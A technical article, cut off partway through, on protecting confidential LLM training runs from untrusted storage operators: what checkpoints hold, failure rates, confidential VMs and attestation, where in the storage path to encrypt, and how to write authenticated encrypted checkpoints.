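# Encrypted checkpoints, storage and data loading for confidential AI training runs

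## What a training run stores, and whom it must be protected from

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, over weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of synchronized GPUs. A server loses the contents of its memory when it fails or restarts, so the training program periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to durable storage. After a failure, the program loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. The same storage system usually supplies the training data.

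On an ordinary cluster, storage administrators can read and change all of this. That is a problem for a developer that rents machines from a company it does not fully trust, or for organisations that pool data none of them may disclose. Processors and GPUs now come with hardware that protects data in memory from the machine's operator, but it does not protect data on disk. A confidential training run therefore has to encrypt what it stores, with many machines writing terabytes at a time.

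### What a checkpoint holds

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) lists what ByteDance saves from its training runs. Most of the bytes come from GPU memory: the weights, a second copy of the weights at 32-bit precision, and two running averages per parameter kept by Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights). One average is of the parameter's gradient (the momentum) and the other is of its squared gradient (the variance). Adam uses both to set the size of the next change. GPUs compute with 16-bit weights for speed, but a single change is often too small to register at 16 bits, so the run also keeps the 32-bit copy. ByteDance also saves the step counter, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the state of the data loader from CPU memory. The data loader's state records how far the run has read into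 its data and includes text that it has read but not yet used.

The CPU part of a checkpoint is tiny. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 MB of this metadata beside 95 GB of weights and optimizer state for a 7-billion-parameter model. A run still cannot resume correctly without it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's researchers do not let a run skip a batch or train on one twice. Meta's system therefore saves the position in the data at every step, but the weights and optimizer state only every 100 steps. Anyone able to edit the saved position could make a run repeat or skip data without changing the stored weights.

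An illustrative run serves as the example from here on. It trains 405 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, in 128 servers of eight GPUs each. The parameter count is that of the largest Llama 3 model, and MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses it as one of four standard sizes in its checkpoint storage test. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 4 each for the 32-bit copy, the momentum and the variance, 14 in all:

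405 × 10⁹ parameters × 14 bytes = 5.67 × 10¹² bytes = 5.67 TB

If every GPU writes a different piece, each writes about 5.5 GB and each server about 44 GB. Such a piece is a shard.

Published sizes are close to this, and most of the differences come from what is counted and in which units. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or exactly 14 bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's guide to checkpoint compression gives 782 GB for a model of the same size. NVIDIA counts in binary gigabytes, so its figure is 840 GB in decimal units, or 12 bytes per parameter. It includes 2 bytes of gradients, which ByteDance's list does not, and leaves out the 4-byte copy of the weights. On that basis, the illustrative checkpoint would be 4.86 TB. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a production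 cluster with 504 GPUs, reports a measured size between the two, at 1,295 GB per checkpoint for a 102-billion-parameter model, or about 12.7 bytes per parameter.

In practice, shards are not all the same size. On Lablup's cluster, 48 of the 60 training servers wrote about 26 GB each, and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. A checkpoint can also contain many files. Maurya and colleagues counted 204 in one checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model on only 16 GPUs. These files are meaningful only as a complete set, which matters for security as much as for speed.

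### Why runs save so often

In synchronous training every GPU waits for the others at each step, so one failure can stop the whole job. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Each interruption loses the work done since the last checkpoint. In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues calculate that with a save every 30 minutes, one failure on that cluster forces the run to repeat 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average.

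Salpekar and colleagues report a somewhat lower rate in newer figures from Meta, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. At the newer rate, the illustrative run would stop once every 3.4 days. Lablup recorded a higher rate, with 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours on 60 servers with a new generation of GPUs, although the operators caused some of these themselves. That rate would mean a stop about every 26 hours on 128 servers. Scaling by server count in this way is rough. Meta gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate predicted by scaling up its 32,000-GPU job in proportion.

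Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs, almost exactly the size of the illustrative run, that went through 28 separate runs in 10 days, partly because of faults and partly because its engineers kept changing the training method. Operators of a confidential run this size should expect to read a checkpoint back from untrusted storage at least every few days, and perhaps two or three times a day.

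How often to save is a trade-off. If a save costs the run δ seconds, the interval between saves is T and the mean time between failures is M, the run loses a fraction of its time equal to

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time lost to saving, and the second is the time lost to repeating work after failures. Their sum is smallest at T = √(2δM), the Young/Daly formula. Lablup estimated δ at 18 seconds for the main phase of its training. At that value, the illustrative run should save every 31 minutes at Lablup's failure rate and every 54 minutes at Meta's, and it would lose between 1 and 2% of its time. The loss at the best interval is √(2δ/M), so encryption that made each save take four times as long would double the loss.

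Checkpoint intervals vary more in practice than the formula would suggest. NVIDIA describes saves every 15 to 30 minutes as normal. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), on DeepSeek's cluster, gives five minutes as typical. VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* describes an 800-billion-parameter run that saved every 40 minutes. Lablup's cluster went more than two hours between saves for most of its run, about three times the optimal interval. At one save every half hour, the illustrative run writes 48 checkpoints, or 272 TB, a day.

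A checkpoint is often read by a different run from the one that wrote it. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan et al.) reports how often ByteDance's jobs had to load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs over six months: 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move to a later stage of training, and 19,844 times for evaluation. On a confidential cluster, each of those jobs would need access to the decryption key.

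### Where the files go

Large clusters keep their checkpoints on a parallel file system or a similar system, which splits files across many storage servers and lets thousands of machines read and write at the same time. Slides from SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, list two at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States: a Lustre system with 100 PB of space and 650 GB/s of bandwidth, and a DAOS system with 220 PB and 30 TB/s. At full bandwidth, the Lustre system could write the illustrative checkpoint in about nine seconds. Companies also use their own systems, such as Meta's Tectonic, or general ones such as HDFS and the Ceph object store.

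Old checkpoints accumulate in storage. Over 55 days, the space in use on Lablup's storage grew by about 510 TB, mostly because of checkpoints. An intruder in such a system would find hundreds of old but genuine checkpoints.

### Protection for data in memory

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine to protect code and data while they are in use. A confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, is a TEE large enough for a whole operating system and its programs. The processor detects tampering with the VM's memory and encrypts it with keys that the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server) don't have. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had limited memory. Confidential VMs can use terabytes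 of memory (*OTRO*, 2026), which makes AI workloads feasible.

GPU confidential mode extends the boundary to the accelerator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on these two generations. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, closes the management and debugging paths into tenant data, and encrypts what it sends to the CPU. By default, no device may access a confidential VM's memory, so the CPU and GPU exchange ciphertext through a bounce buffer, a region of unprotected memory. Trusted device I/O, a newer hardware feature, removes the need for this buffer where both the CPU and GPU support it. A confidential VM can have at most eight GPUs, so the illustrative run consists of 128 confidential VMs, and someone has to establish trust in each of them.

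They do this through attestation. When a machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, using a key whose certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one it expects before sending secrets. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a confidential GPU server as needing both an Intel TDX statement for the VM and a separate NVIDIA report for the GPU. In a confidential training run, the remote party is typically a key broker, a service that sends decryption keys to machines that pass the check. Attestation only identifies the software, so a machine still passes if the approved training program writes its weights to disk unencrypted.

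Authenticated encryption hides data and also detects any change to it. The usual form is AES-GCM, which takes a secret key K, a 96-bit number N called the nonce, and the plaintext. AES turns the key, the nonce and a running counter i into pseudorandom blocks, and the sender combines each block with a block of plaintext by exclusive-or:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

The sender also computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two differ. The encryption and the tag are secure only if no nonce is used twice under one key. If two successive checkpoints shared a nonce and key, a storage operator holding both files could XOR them. The pseudorandom blocks would cancel, so Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ P′ᵢ, which exposes how the weights changed from one save to the next. Reusing nonces also reveals enough about the tag computation for an attacker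 to forge tags.

### Where the protection ends

TEEs protect data in memory but not on disk, as Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues point out in *ROLLBACCINE* (2025). An attacker can access the disk directly or use privileged code in the host's operating system to intercept disk operations. Lablup traced the path a shard takes when it is saved on an ordinary cluster, from GPU memory through a staging buffer and the operating system's page cache to the storage server. The table shows where exposure begins on this path once the confidential hardware that Asad and Grunseid describe is added, assuming that files and network traffic are not yet encrypted.

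| Where the shard is | Who can read it in plaintext |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | The training program |
| GPU driver's bounce buffer, in unprotected memory | Nobody: the contents are ciphertext |
| Staging buffer in the confidential VM's memory | Software inside the VM |
| Page cache in the confidential VM's memory | Software inside the VM |
| Kernel's bounce buffer for disk and network traffic, in unprotected memory | The host's operator |
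| Storage network | The host's operator and the network's operator |
| Storage servers and their disks | The storage operator, and any intruder there |

NVIDIA's driver encrypts data before placing it in the GPU's bounce buffer. The confidential VM's kernel has a separate bounce buffer for virtual disks and network cards, and it copies traffic into that buffer without encrypting it. Asad and Grunseid confirmed by tracing that the kernel's buffer carried disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic. A program that saves its weights to an ordinary file from inside a confidential VM therefore exposes them to the host, even when every hardware protection is on and attestation has succeeded. To prevent this, the program or its operating system has to encrypt the shard before it leaves the VM's private memory.

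Reading data back from storage puts its integrity at risk as well. A restarting run reads 5.67 TB from storage, and the data loader reads text from it throughout training. On the link between CPU and GPU, AES-GCM also stops an attacker from resending an old message, because each end keeps its own count of messages and uses the count as the nonce. Stored files lack this protection, because the process that wrote a file may have crashed and the process that reads it starts without a count. An attacker can therefore substitute last week's checkpoint, along with its original nonce and tag, and it will decrypt without an error.

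### The threat model

The adversary is a storage operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers. It can read, alter, delete, reorder or replay any file at any time, and may collude with whoever runs the hosts and the network. The run's owner trusts the chip makers, the cryptography and the software whose measurement the owner has approved. Chu and colleagues make much the same assumptions and call them standard for systems built on TEEs.

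The obvious danger is that someone reads the checkpoint. To run the model, a thief needs only the 16-bit weights, which take up 810 GB of the illustrative checkpoint. With the optimizer state, the thief could also continue training it. Encryption prevents this but leaves the sizes and times of writes visible. An operator who sees 5.67 TB arrive every half hour can divide by 14 bytes per parameter and make a good guess at the number of parameters.

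Altering files does less obvious damage. An attacker could change training text to plant a behaviour in the model, edit the weights directly, or even take over the program that loads the files. PyTorch, the most common training framework, saves checkpoints in a format based on Python's pickle. Loading a doctored pickle file can run the attacker's code inside the confidential VM, unless the loader accepts only tensors and plain data.

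An attacker can reorder stored pieces without forging any of them. Many layers of a language model have the same shape, so a loader that checks only shapes would accept layer 40's file in place of layer 41's. If the run encrypted the two files separately under one key, both authentication tags would still verify after the swap. The encryption therefore has to tie each piece to its proper place.

Rollback, in which an attacker replays old state, is the hardest attack to notice. Chu and colleagues observe that a running program can detect it by keeping checksums in memory, but that an attacker can erase them by crashing the program first. An attacker targeting a training run doesn't need to cause a crash, because the run will stop by itself within days. Loading an old checkpoint isn't proof of an attack either, since ByteDance's engineers sometimes deliberately roll a run back several steps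 after changing the code, to check that it still produces the same results.

Encryption cannot stop an operator from erasing a disk. A confidential run can detect a missing shard and refuse to resume from a partial checkpoint, but it cannot guarantee that training continues. Denial of service is outside the threat model because the operator can always cut the power or withhold the files. NVIDIA excludes it for the same reason.

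Physical attacks on the chips are also out of scope unless stated otherwise. Chu and colleagues exclude both physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or similar traces. NVIDIA aims to withstand basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe link or the memory bus, but not sophisticated ones.

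## Choosing where in the storage path to encrypt

A shard passes through several layers of software and hardware between the training program and the drive, and any of them can encrypt it. The encrypting layer and those before it must be trustworthy because they handle plaintext, while later layers handle only ciphertext. In a confidential run, the trust boundary is the edge of the confidential VM unless attested hardware extends it.

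The usual places to encrypt, in order from the program to the storage device, are the library that writes checkpoints, the file-system client, a virtual disk, the network card, the storage server and the drive. Each has different information about the data. A checkpoint library can tie the ciphertext to a description such as layer 40 of step 120,000, whereas a drive has only sector numbers. Storage vendors commonly encrypt in the drive or the server because applications then need no changes.

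### Drives and storage servers

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data as it writes and decrypts it as it reads. Dell's *Data Encryption at Rest* describes the PowerScale system, in which each drive has its own AES-256 key and the storage software generates a second key that locks the first. Anyone who pulls a drive out of its server gets unreadable data. But while the drive is in place, the server has unlocked it, so an administrator of that server can read everything on it.

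Encryption in the server's own software has the same weakness. Qumulo's file system encrypts all data and metadata and distributes the master key to every node in the storage cluster. Dell's ECS object store also accepts keys from customers through Amazon's S3 interface, but the client sends the key with each request, so the server still handles both the key and the plaintext. ECS leaves object and bucket names unencrypted because encrypting them would interfere with its index.

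These features have a narrower purpose. IBM describes the encryption in one of its storage systems as protection for data on discarded, lost or stolen devices. This is useful because a large cluster regularly replaces failed drives, any of which could hold pieces of a checkpoint. But it doesn't protect against an administrator who can log in to the server. Encrypting the storage network with TLS or IPsec doesn't either, because the server decrypts the traffic on arrival.

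### File systems that encrypt on the client

A parallel file system has a client, usually a kernel module, on every compute node. In a confidential run, the client is inside the confidential VM, so it can encrypt files before they reach the host or the storage servers.

Lustre offers this. Dilger (2026), in *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond*, counts most of the world's 100 largest supercomputers among its users, along with AI systems at xAI and NVIDIA. Lustre relies on fscrypt, a library in the Linux kernel that several other file systems share. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* explains the steps. A user marks an empty directory as encrypted and gives the client a master key. For each new file, the client picks a random 16-byte nonce and derives a key for that file alone:

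K_file = HKDF-SHA512(master key, nonce)

HKDF is a standard one-way function for turning one key into many. The client encrypts each block of the file, normally 4,096 bytes, under the file's key. The server stores the ciphertext and the nonce, which are useless without the master key. Only the clients need the master keys, according to the Lustre documentation that Simmons posted to a Linux mailing list. CephFS, the file system built on Ceph, uses fscrypt in the same way, and according to Ceph's documentation, its servers have no information about the policies or keys.

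*Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) lists file sizes, permissions, timestamps and extended attributes as metadata that stays readable. Lustre has been able to encrypt file names since version 2.15, but files from version 2.14 keep their plaintext names after an upgrade. Buisson (2024) says that name encryption is off by default and that administrators turn it on from Lustre's management server. The adversary controls that server under this threat model, so a confidential VM should check the setting itself before it writes anything.

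Lustre can still stripe an encrypted file over many servers and read any part of it, because each encrypted block is exactly as long as the plaintext block and doesn't depend on its neighbours (Buisson, 2024). Administrators can also move or mirror encrypted files without the key. Backups are harder because a tool without the key gets a file length rounded up to a whole block and can't recover the full encrypted name, so it can't restore the file correctly (Buisson, 2023). As of April 2026, Lustre's developers were still working on a fix.

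Client-side encryption prevents the servers from compressing or deduplicating data effectively. Ciphertext looks random, so it doesn't compress, and when each file has a separate key, two copies of the same file produce different ciphertext. The client can instead compress data before encrypting it. Dilger lists client-side compression among the features for Lustre 2.18, and Blagodarenko (2023) had earlier listed support for combining it with encryption as future work. Losing deduplication matters little for checkpoints, because nearly every number in them changes between saves. It matters more for training data if several projects keep copies of the same text.

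IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, also gives each file its own key. It encrypts that key with a master key and stores the result in an attribute of the file. IBM's *Preparation for encryption* describes a separate server that holds the master keys and gives them to nodes it has authenticated. As documented, this design is close to Lustre's, but IBM promises weaker protection. IBM's *Encryption*, from the documentation for the older release 5.0.0, states that Storage Scale encrypts data but not metadata. It also states that the encryption protects against stolen disks and unprivileged users but cannot protect against "deliberate malicious acts by a cluster administrator".

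That is the adversary here, and the design leaves such a person several ways to obtain plaintext. Storage Scale uses a policy to determine which new files to encrypt, so an administrator who changed the policy could cause the next checkpoint to reach the disks in plaintext. IBM's *Encryption and backup/restore* states that Storage Scale also hands data to backup programs in plaintext. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns that a node can keep decrypted file contents on a local cache drive if the configuration allows it. For a confidential VM, that drive would belong to the untrusted host.

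Encrypting in CPU software can also prevent the use of NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly between storage and GPU memory. IBM doesn't support GPUDirect Storage for encrypted files, so their data takes a slower path through the CPU.

### Why disk encryption does not detect changes

For file contents, fscrypt normally uses AES-XTS, the standard method for encrypting disks. It preserves length, so a 4,096-byte block becomes exactly 4,096 bytes of ciphertext, and a file system needs no extra space for it. XTS uses two keys, K₁ and K₂. For the 16-byte piece number j in block number i, it computes a mask T from the position and applies it before and after AES:

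T = AES_K₂(i) ⊗ αʲ

C = AES_K₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here ⊗ is multiplication in a finite field and α is a fixed constant. The mask makes equal plaintexts encrypt to different ciphertexts in different places. But there are no spare bytes for a fresh nonce or an authentication tag. The kernel documentation gives this as the reason fscrypt has no authenticated mode.

Without a nonce, the same plaintext in the same place under the same key gives the same ciphertext. If a run overwrites a checkpoint file in place, an operator who compares the two versions can tell which 16-byte blocks stayed the same. This would reveal frozen layers, which training leaves unchanged. Writing each checkpoint to a new file avoids this, because fscrypt gives each new file a new key.

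The missing tag is the bigger problem, because any ciphertext decrypts to something and the reader gets no error after an attacker has changed it. Buisson notes that if someone writes one byte, decryption returns garbage. A changed piece turns into 16 random bytes, or eight random 16-bit weights. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, a random value has about an even chance of exceeding 1 in magnitude, while trained weights are mostly far smaller. The attacker can choose which pieces to corrupt but not the resulting values.

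An operator who wants a more precise result can reuse genuine ciphertext. After the run overwrites a file, the operator can put an older version of a 16-byte block back in the same place, which restores the old plaintext exactly. Giving each file its own key doesn't prevent the operator from swapping whole layers, because the server stores the nonces and can swap them along with the files.

This is consistent with fscrypt's documented guarantee, which is confidentiality against an attacker who obtains a copy of the storage from a single point in time. If the attacker can alter the files before an authorised user reads them, fscrypt guarantees neither confidentiality nor authenticity. A storage operator can see and alter every version, so the guarantee does not cover it.

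### Virtual disks and dm-integrity

Encryption can also happen one layer lower, beneath the file system. The host gives the confidential VM a virtual disk, and a Linux component called dm-crypt encrypts every sector the VM writes to it. The VM manages the file system on that disk, so file names, sizes and timestamps are encrypted too. The operator sees only which sectors the VM reads and writes, and when.

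By default, dm-crypt uses AES-XTS with the sector number as i, so it has the weaknesses described above. Another component, dm-integrity, reserves space beside each sector for a tag, and for a nonce if the cipher needs one. With AES-GCM, the tag and nonce take 16 + 12 = 28 bytes per 4,096-byte sector, or 0.7%, which would add about 39 GB to the illustrative checkpoint.

The extra disk traffic from integrity tags matters more than the space they take up. *Hazel* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that dm-integrity keeps its tags in separate sectors, so each read needs a second read for the tag, and each write must also read, change and rewrite a tag sector. If the system crashed between writing the data and writing the tag, the two would not match, and valid data would appear to have been tampered with. To prevent this, dm-integrity first writes everything to a journal, which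 can halve write speed. In the paper's single-drive tests, AES-XTS ran at the disk's full speed with about 30% CPU use. Adding integrity raised CPU use to 50% with a combined cipher and to 80% with separate encryption and hashing.

Encryption and integrity checks affect read speed differently inside a confidential VM, where the kernel's bounce buffer already slows the disk. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports unencrypted reads from a fast local drive at 13.4 GB/s in an ordinary VM and 6.6 GB/s in a confidential one. AES-XTS cut the confidential VM's speed to 4.1 GB/s, and adding a SHA-256 integrity check didn't reduce it further. In the ordinary VM, adding the same check cut the speed from 10.3 to 5.9 GB/s. Results from an ordinary server are therefore a poor guide to how much dm-integrity will slow a confidential run.

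Even with tags, a virtual disk accepts an old sector that comes with its old tag. Adding another component, dm-x, addresses this with a Merkle tree, in which each node hashes the nodes below it. The top hash depends on every sector, so a VM that keeps a copy of it can detect any replay. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this combination cut sequential read speed by 54% and write speed by 63%, on drives slower than 300 MB/s. Chu and colleagues' system, ROLLBACCINE, uses replicas instead.

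Virtual disks suit data that belongs to one machine, but they are hard to share, which is the main obstacle to using them for a training run. An ordinary file system is designed for a disk that one machine controls, and two VMs that mount it at once will corrupt it. Buisson (2018) tried dm-crypt on a large file stored in Lustre and needed a second shared file system on top before one client could see another's changes. Even then, 14 of 145 multi-client tests failed. The illustrative run could give each of its 128 VMs a private disk, but restarting on other machines would require attaching the right disks to them, and an evaluation job would need disks that the training run still has open.

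### Encrypting in the network card

Many clusters keep their drives in separate storage servers and reach them through NVMe over Fabrics, a network protocol that lets a machine use a remote drive almost as if it were local. In October 2025, Chrapek and colleagues published a secure version called sNVMe-oF, which they have since renamed Hazel. It moves the cryptography to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and encryption hardware.

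Their threat model is close to the one here. The adversary may be a cluster administrator, and the drives may be hostile, but side channels and denial of service are out of scope. The design relies on a trusted service on each compute host, normally on its network card, and another on each storage server. Both must run in attested TEEs, and a key broker checks them and supplies their keys.

A write goes through these steps:

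1. The confidential VM sends the data to the service on its host's network card.
2. The card encrypts each sector with AES-GCM and binds it to its sector number, so that nobody can move it elsewhere unnoticed.
3. The card places the nonce and the tag in a small metadata field that some data-centre drives store next to each sector. The drive writes the data and the field together, so a crash cannot separate them and no journal is necessary.
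4. For the trip across the network, the card adds a short code computed from the nonce and a running count, which exposes replayed messages.
5. The service on the storage server checks the code, writes the sector and updates a Merkle tree.

The tree covers the nonces instead of the data. Every write uses a new nonce, so an old sector has an old nonce that no longer matches the tree. Nonces are small, and the system groups 340 of them under each of the lowest nodes it keeps in memory. For a 1 PB drive, this shrinks the tree from at least 3.9 TB to about 12 GB. The server reports a write as complete before it has updated the tree, so it needs to track pending updates in a few kilobytes of memory that survives a crash.

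Many machines encrypting under one key could easily repeat a nonce, so the broker leases each host its own range of counter values, enough for 1 TB of writes. The illustrative run writes 272 TB a day, so each server would need about two leases a day.

The prototype connects two machines over a 100 Gbit/s link. An NVIDIA BlueField-3 card on the compute side ran the encryption service. Large reads slowed by 1 to 2% and large writes by up to 3%. For the AI test, Chrapek and colleagues used MLPerf Storage, which imitates the reads of a training job without needing GPUs. They simulated 16 H100 GPUs training an image classifier and one H100 training a medical-imaging model, on files of about 140 MB. Throughput fell by 1 to 2%, which is the basis for the claim that the system slows AI training by as little as 2%.

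This is good evidence that large reads can be fully protected with little overhead. It is weaker evidence for checkpoints, which are mostly writes, or for a hundred servers writing at once. Small random writes lost about 70% of their operations per second in the October version, because each write also needs the nonces of its neighbours. A training run could mostly avoid small random writes by writing large shards.

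Data also needs protection between the VM and the card. Encryption starts on the card, so an ordinary bounce buffer would expose the data to the host. Chrapek and colleagues suggest trusted device I/O as a solution, but they mention neither that nor a confidential VM when describing the test machines. Sommer and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that hardware with trusted device I/O was not yet widely available.

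### Encrypting in the checkpoint library

The checkpoint library is the encryption point closest to the data. The training program gets a key from the key broker, encrypts each shard with an authenticated cipher and writes an ordinary file. The storage system needs no new features, and neither the file-system client nor the network card handles the plaintext.

Authenticated ciphers can also authenticate data that they don't encrypt, such as a label giving the run, step and shard. If the library includes such a label, swapping the files of model layers 40 and 41 causes an error on loading. Lower storage layers can't detect the swap by themselves because they don't have information about what each file should contain.

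CVM-Store, by Sommer and colleagues, is a library that an application uses in place of normal file operations. It controls a local drive directly from inside the confidential VM. Data has to pass through a bounce buffer anyway, so the library encrypts it during that copy, and prepares the next piece while the drive is fetching the previous one. For large objects, using one core, it came within about 1% of the drive's raw write speed and within 1 to 19% of its raw read speed, which is faster than the kernel's normal path without encryption.

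CVM-Store needs a drive assigned to a single VM, so it can't serve as the shared store for 128 VMs. Much of its speed comes from AEGIS, a newer cipher that ran about six times as fast as AES-GCM in the CVM-Store tests. AES-GCM would still be fast enough for many runs. It reached 4.2 GB/s per core in a confidential VM in those tests. At that rate, encrypting one server's 44 GB takes about ten seconds on one core, or a little over one second split evenly across eight.

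Chrapek and colleagues decided against protecting data at the file-system level because keeping the protection consistent across many machines scaled worse than at the level of disk blocks. That objection is fair for files that many machines modify, but a checkpoint shard has one writer and never changes afterwards, so the machines only have to agree on the list of shards. Sommer and colleagues use the same property to compute the hash tree for a write-once file only once.

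The library protects only the files that pass through it. Logs, compiler caches, temporary copies of the data and crash dumps are written to disk without going through it, and a crash dump of the training process may contain the weights.

### What names, sizes and times reveal

An operator who cannot read a file can still learn from its name. A directory called "step_120000" containing "layer_40_rank_0512" reveals the run's progress, the model's depth and the number of GPUs. Encrypting names with fscrypt helps only partly. Its default method uses the same starting value for every name in a directory, so names that share their first 16 or more characters also begin alike when encrypted. Checkpoint file names often share long prefixes. A newer mode, HCTR2, avoids this leak. A checkpoint library can instead use random names and keep the real ones in an encrypted list.

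File sizes can reveal details of the model and the training job. A 16-bit weight matrix of 16,384 by 16,384, the width of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, takes up 536,870,912 bytes. If the program saves each matrix in its own file, the operator can work out the architecture from the directory listing. Larger shards hide the individual matrices but still show how the job divides its state. On Lablup's cluster, anyone could have told from the file sizes alone that 12 of the 60 servers had a different role.

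Padding every server's output to the size of the largest would have hidden this, but would have added about 23% more data. Cutting the encrypted stream into files of equal size, say 1 GB, and padding only the last one from each process adds less. Both methods leave the total size visible.

Write times are the hardest to hide. Regular saves show that training is under way, and a gap followed by a burst of reads shows a failure and a restart. When the saves stop and other machines begin to load the last checkpoint, the operator can guess that training has finished. The run could write dummy checkpoints to hide this, but each would require writing and storing another 5.67 TB. Neither CVM-Store nor fscrypt is designed to hide sizes or access patterns, and most owners will probably have to accept some such leakage.

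### Two cases

The table compares the layers under this threat model. For the network card, it assumes that trusted device I/O protects the link to the VM.

| Where encryption happens | Who holds the key | What the storage operator still sees | Does it detect tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint library | Training program in the confidential VM | File sizes and times, and names unless the library replaces them | Yes, including swapped files if it labels them, but not the replay of a whole old checkpoint |
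| File-system client with fscrypt | Kernel in the confidential VM | File sizes, permissions and times, and names unless name encryption is on | No |
| Virtual disk with dm-crypt | Kernel in the confidential VM | Which sectors the VM uses, and when | Only with dm-integrity, and not the replay of old sectors |
| Network card with sNVMe-oF | Attested service on the card | Which sectors the host uses, and when | Yes, including the replay of old sectors |
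| Storage server | Storage operator | Everything | Not if the operator is the attacker |
| Self-encrypting drive | Drive and storage server | Everything | Not if the operator is the attacker |

A tenant on a shared file system controls only what runs inside its own VMs, so its best choice is to use authenticated encryption in the checkpoint library and protect the training data the same way. Everything else that a VM writes can go to a private virtual disk with dm-crypt and dm-integrity. Those files don't need to survive a restart, so the VM can generate a random key for the disk when it starts and never save it. Adding fscrypt would encrypt the checkpoint twice for little benefit, since random file names hide as much as fscrypt's encrypted names.

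Even with encryption, the tenant is still exposed because the file-system client processes messages from servers the adversary controls. Sommer and colleagues found that SPDK, the disk driver software that CVM-Store builds on, kept internal pointers in memory that a malicious device could reach. File-system client code may well depend on servers being honest in a similar way, so the tenant should include it in any security review.

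An operator who owns the storage but doesn't trust its administrators can also change the servers and the network cards. The sNVMe-oF design fits this case well. It protects the files of unmodified programs, hides their names and detects old sectors, as long as someone other than the storage administrators runs the key broker. But the evidence for it comes from two machines, and it depends on hardware that is still scarce. As a stopgap, the operator could run the file servers in attested confidential VMs, with authenticated disk encryption underneath. This approach adds all the file-server software to what the run must trust, and it works only if the approved software gives administrators no way to log in.

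Storage vendors have also begun to use attestation. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) describes a product that decrypts models and data only after checking the hardware and software that will process them. Customers keep the keys in their own key management systems. For a run that starts now, encrypting in the checkpoint library is the safer choice for the owner too, because it depends on the least new hardware. The owner can add protection in the servers or network cards later without changing the checkpoint format.

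## Writing an encrypted checkpoint

A library that encrypts checkpoints must leave a complete checkpoint in storage even if a machine fails halfway through a save, and it must never use a nonce twice under one key. Ordinary checkpoint libraries already meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet in training than in most other uses of encryption, because a run that fails goes back and repeats steps.

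### The steps of a save

In the illustrative run, 1,024 processes each control one GPU and write one shard of about 5.5 GB. A save goes as follows:

1. The processes agree on the training step whose state they will save.
2. Each process copies its part of the weights and optimizer state from its GPU to the private memory of its confidential VM.
3. It cuts the copy into frames, pieces of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) each.
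4. It encrypts each frame separately with AES-GCM, which adds a 16-byte tag.
5. It writes the frames to a new file with a random name, while the other processes write theirs, and waits for the storage system to confirm that the file is on disk.
6. It sends the file's name and number of frames to one process that acts as coordinator.
7. Once all 1,024 processes have reported, the coordinator writes the manifest, an authenticated list of the shards that make up the checkpoint.

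Training can continue during most of the checkpointing process. Maurya and colleagues point out that weights and optimizer state change only when the optimizer applies its update at the end of a training step. They stay constant during the forward and backward passes, which take up most of the step, so a process can copy them to host memory in the background. The next update must wait only if the copy is unfinished. Encryption and writing then use that copy.

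Each server needs 44 GB of memory for that copy, or twice as much if a new save can start before the previous one has reached storage. Some fast checkpoint systems stage the copy on a local drive instead. In a confidential run, that drive belongs to the host, so the library would have to encrypt the copy before writing it there.

Maurya and colleagues also found that PyTorch's standard save function spent about 22% of its time on serialization, which turns Python objects into a stream of bytes. Most of that work is unnecessary, since a tensor is usually one contiguous block of bytes already. An encrypting library can cut frames directly from that block, which also avoids the risks of the pickle format.

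The remaining state, such as settings and random-number seeds, took up 20 MB on 4 GPUs and 80 MB on 16 in their tests, or about 5 MB per GPU. If that trend held, the illustrative run would have about 5 GB. The library should encrypt this data in frames like everything else.

### Why the manifest comes last

A restarting run ignores any shard that no valid manifest lists. Whatever the moment of a crash, it therefore finds either the new checkpoint or the previous one:

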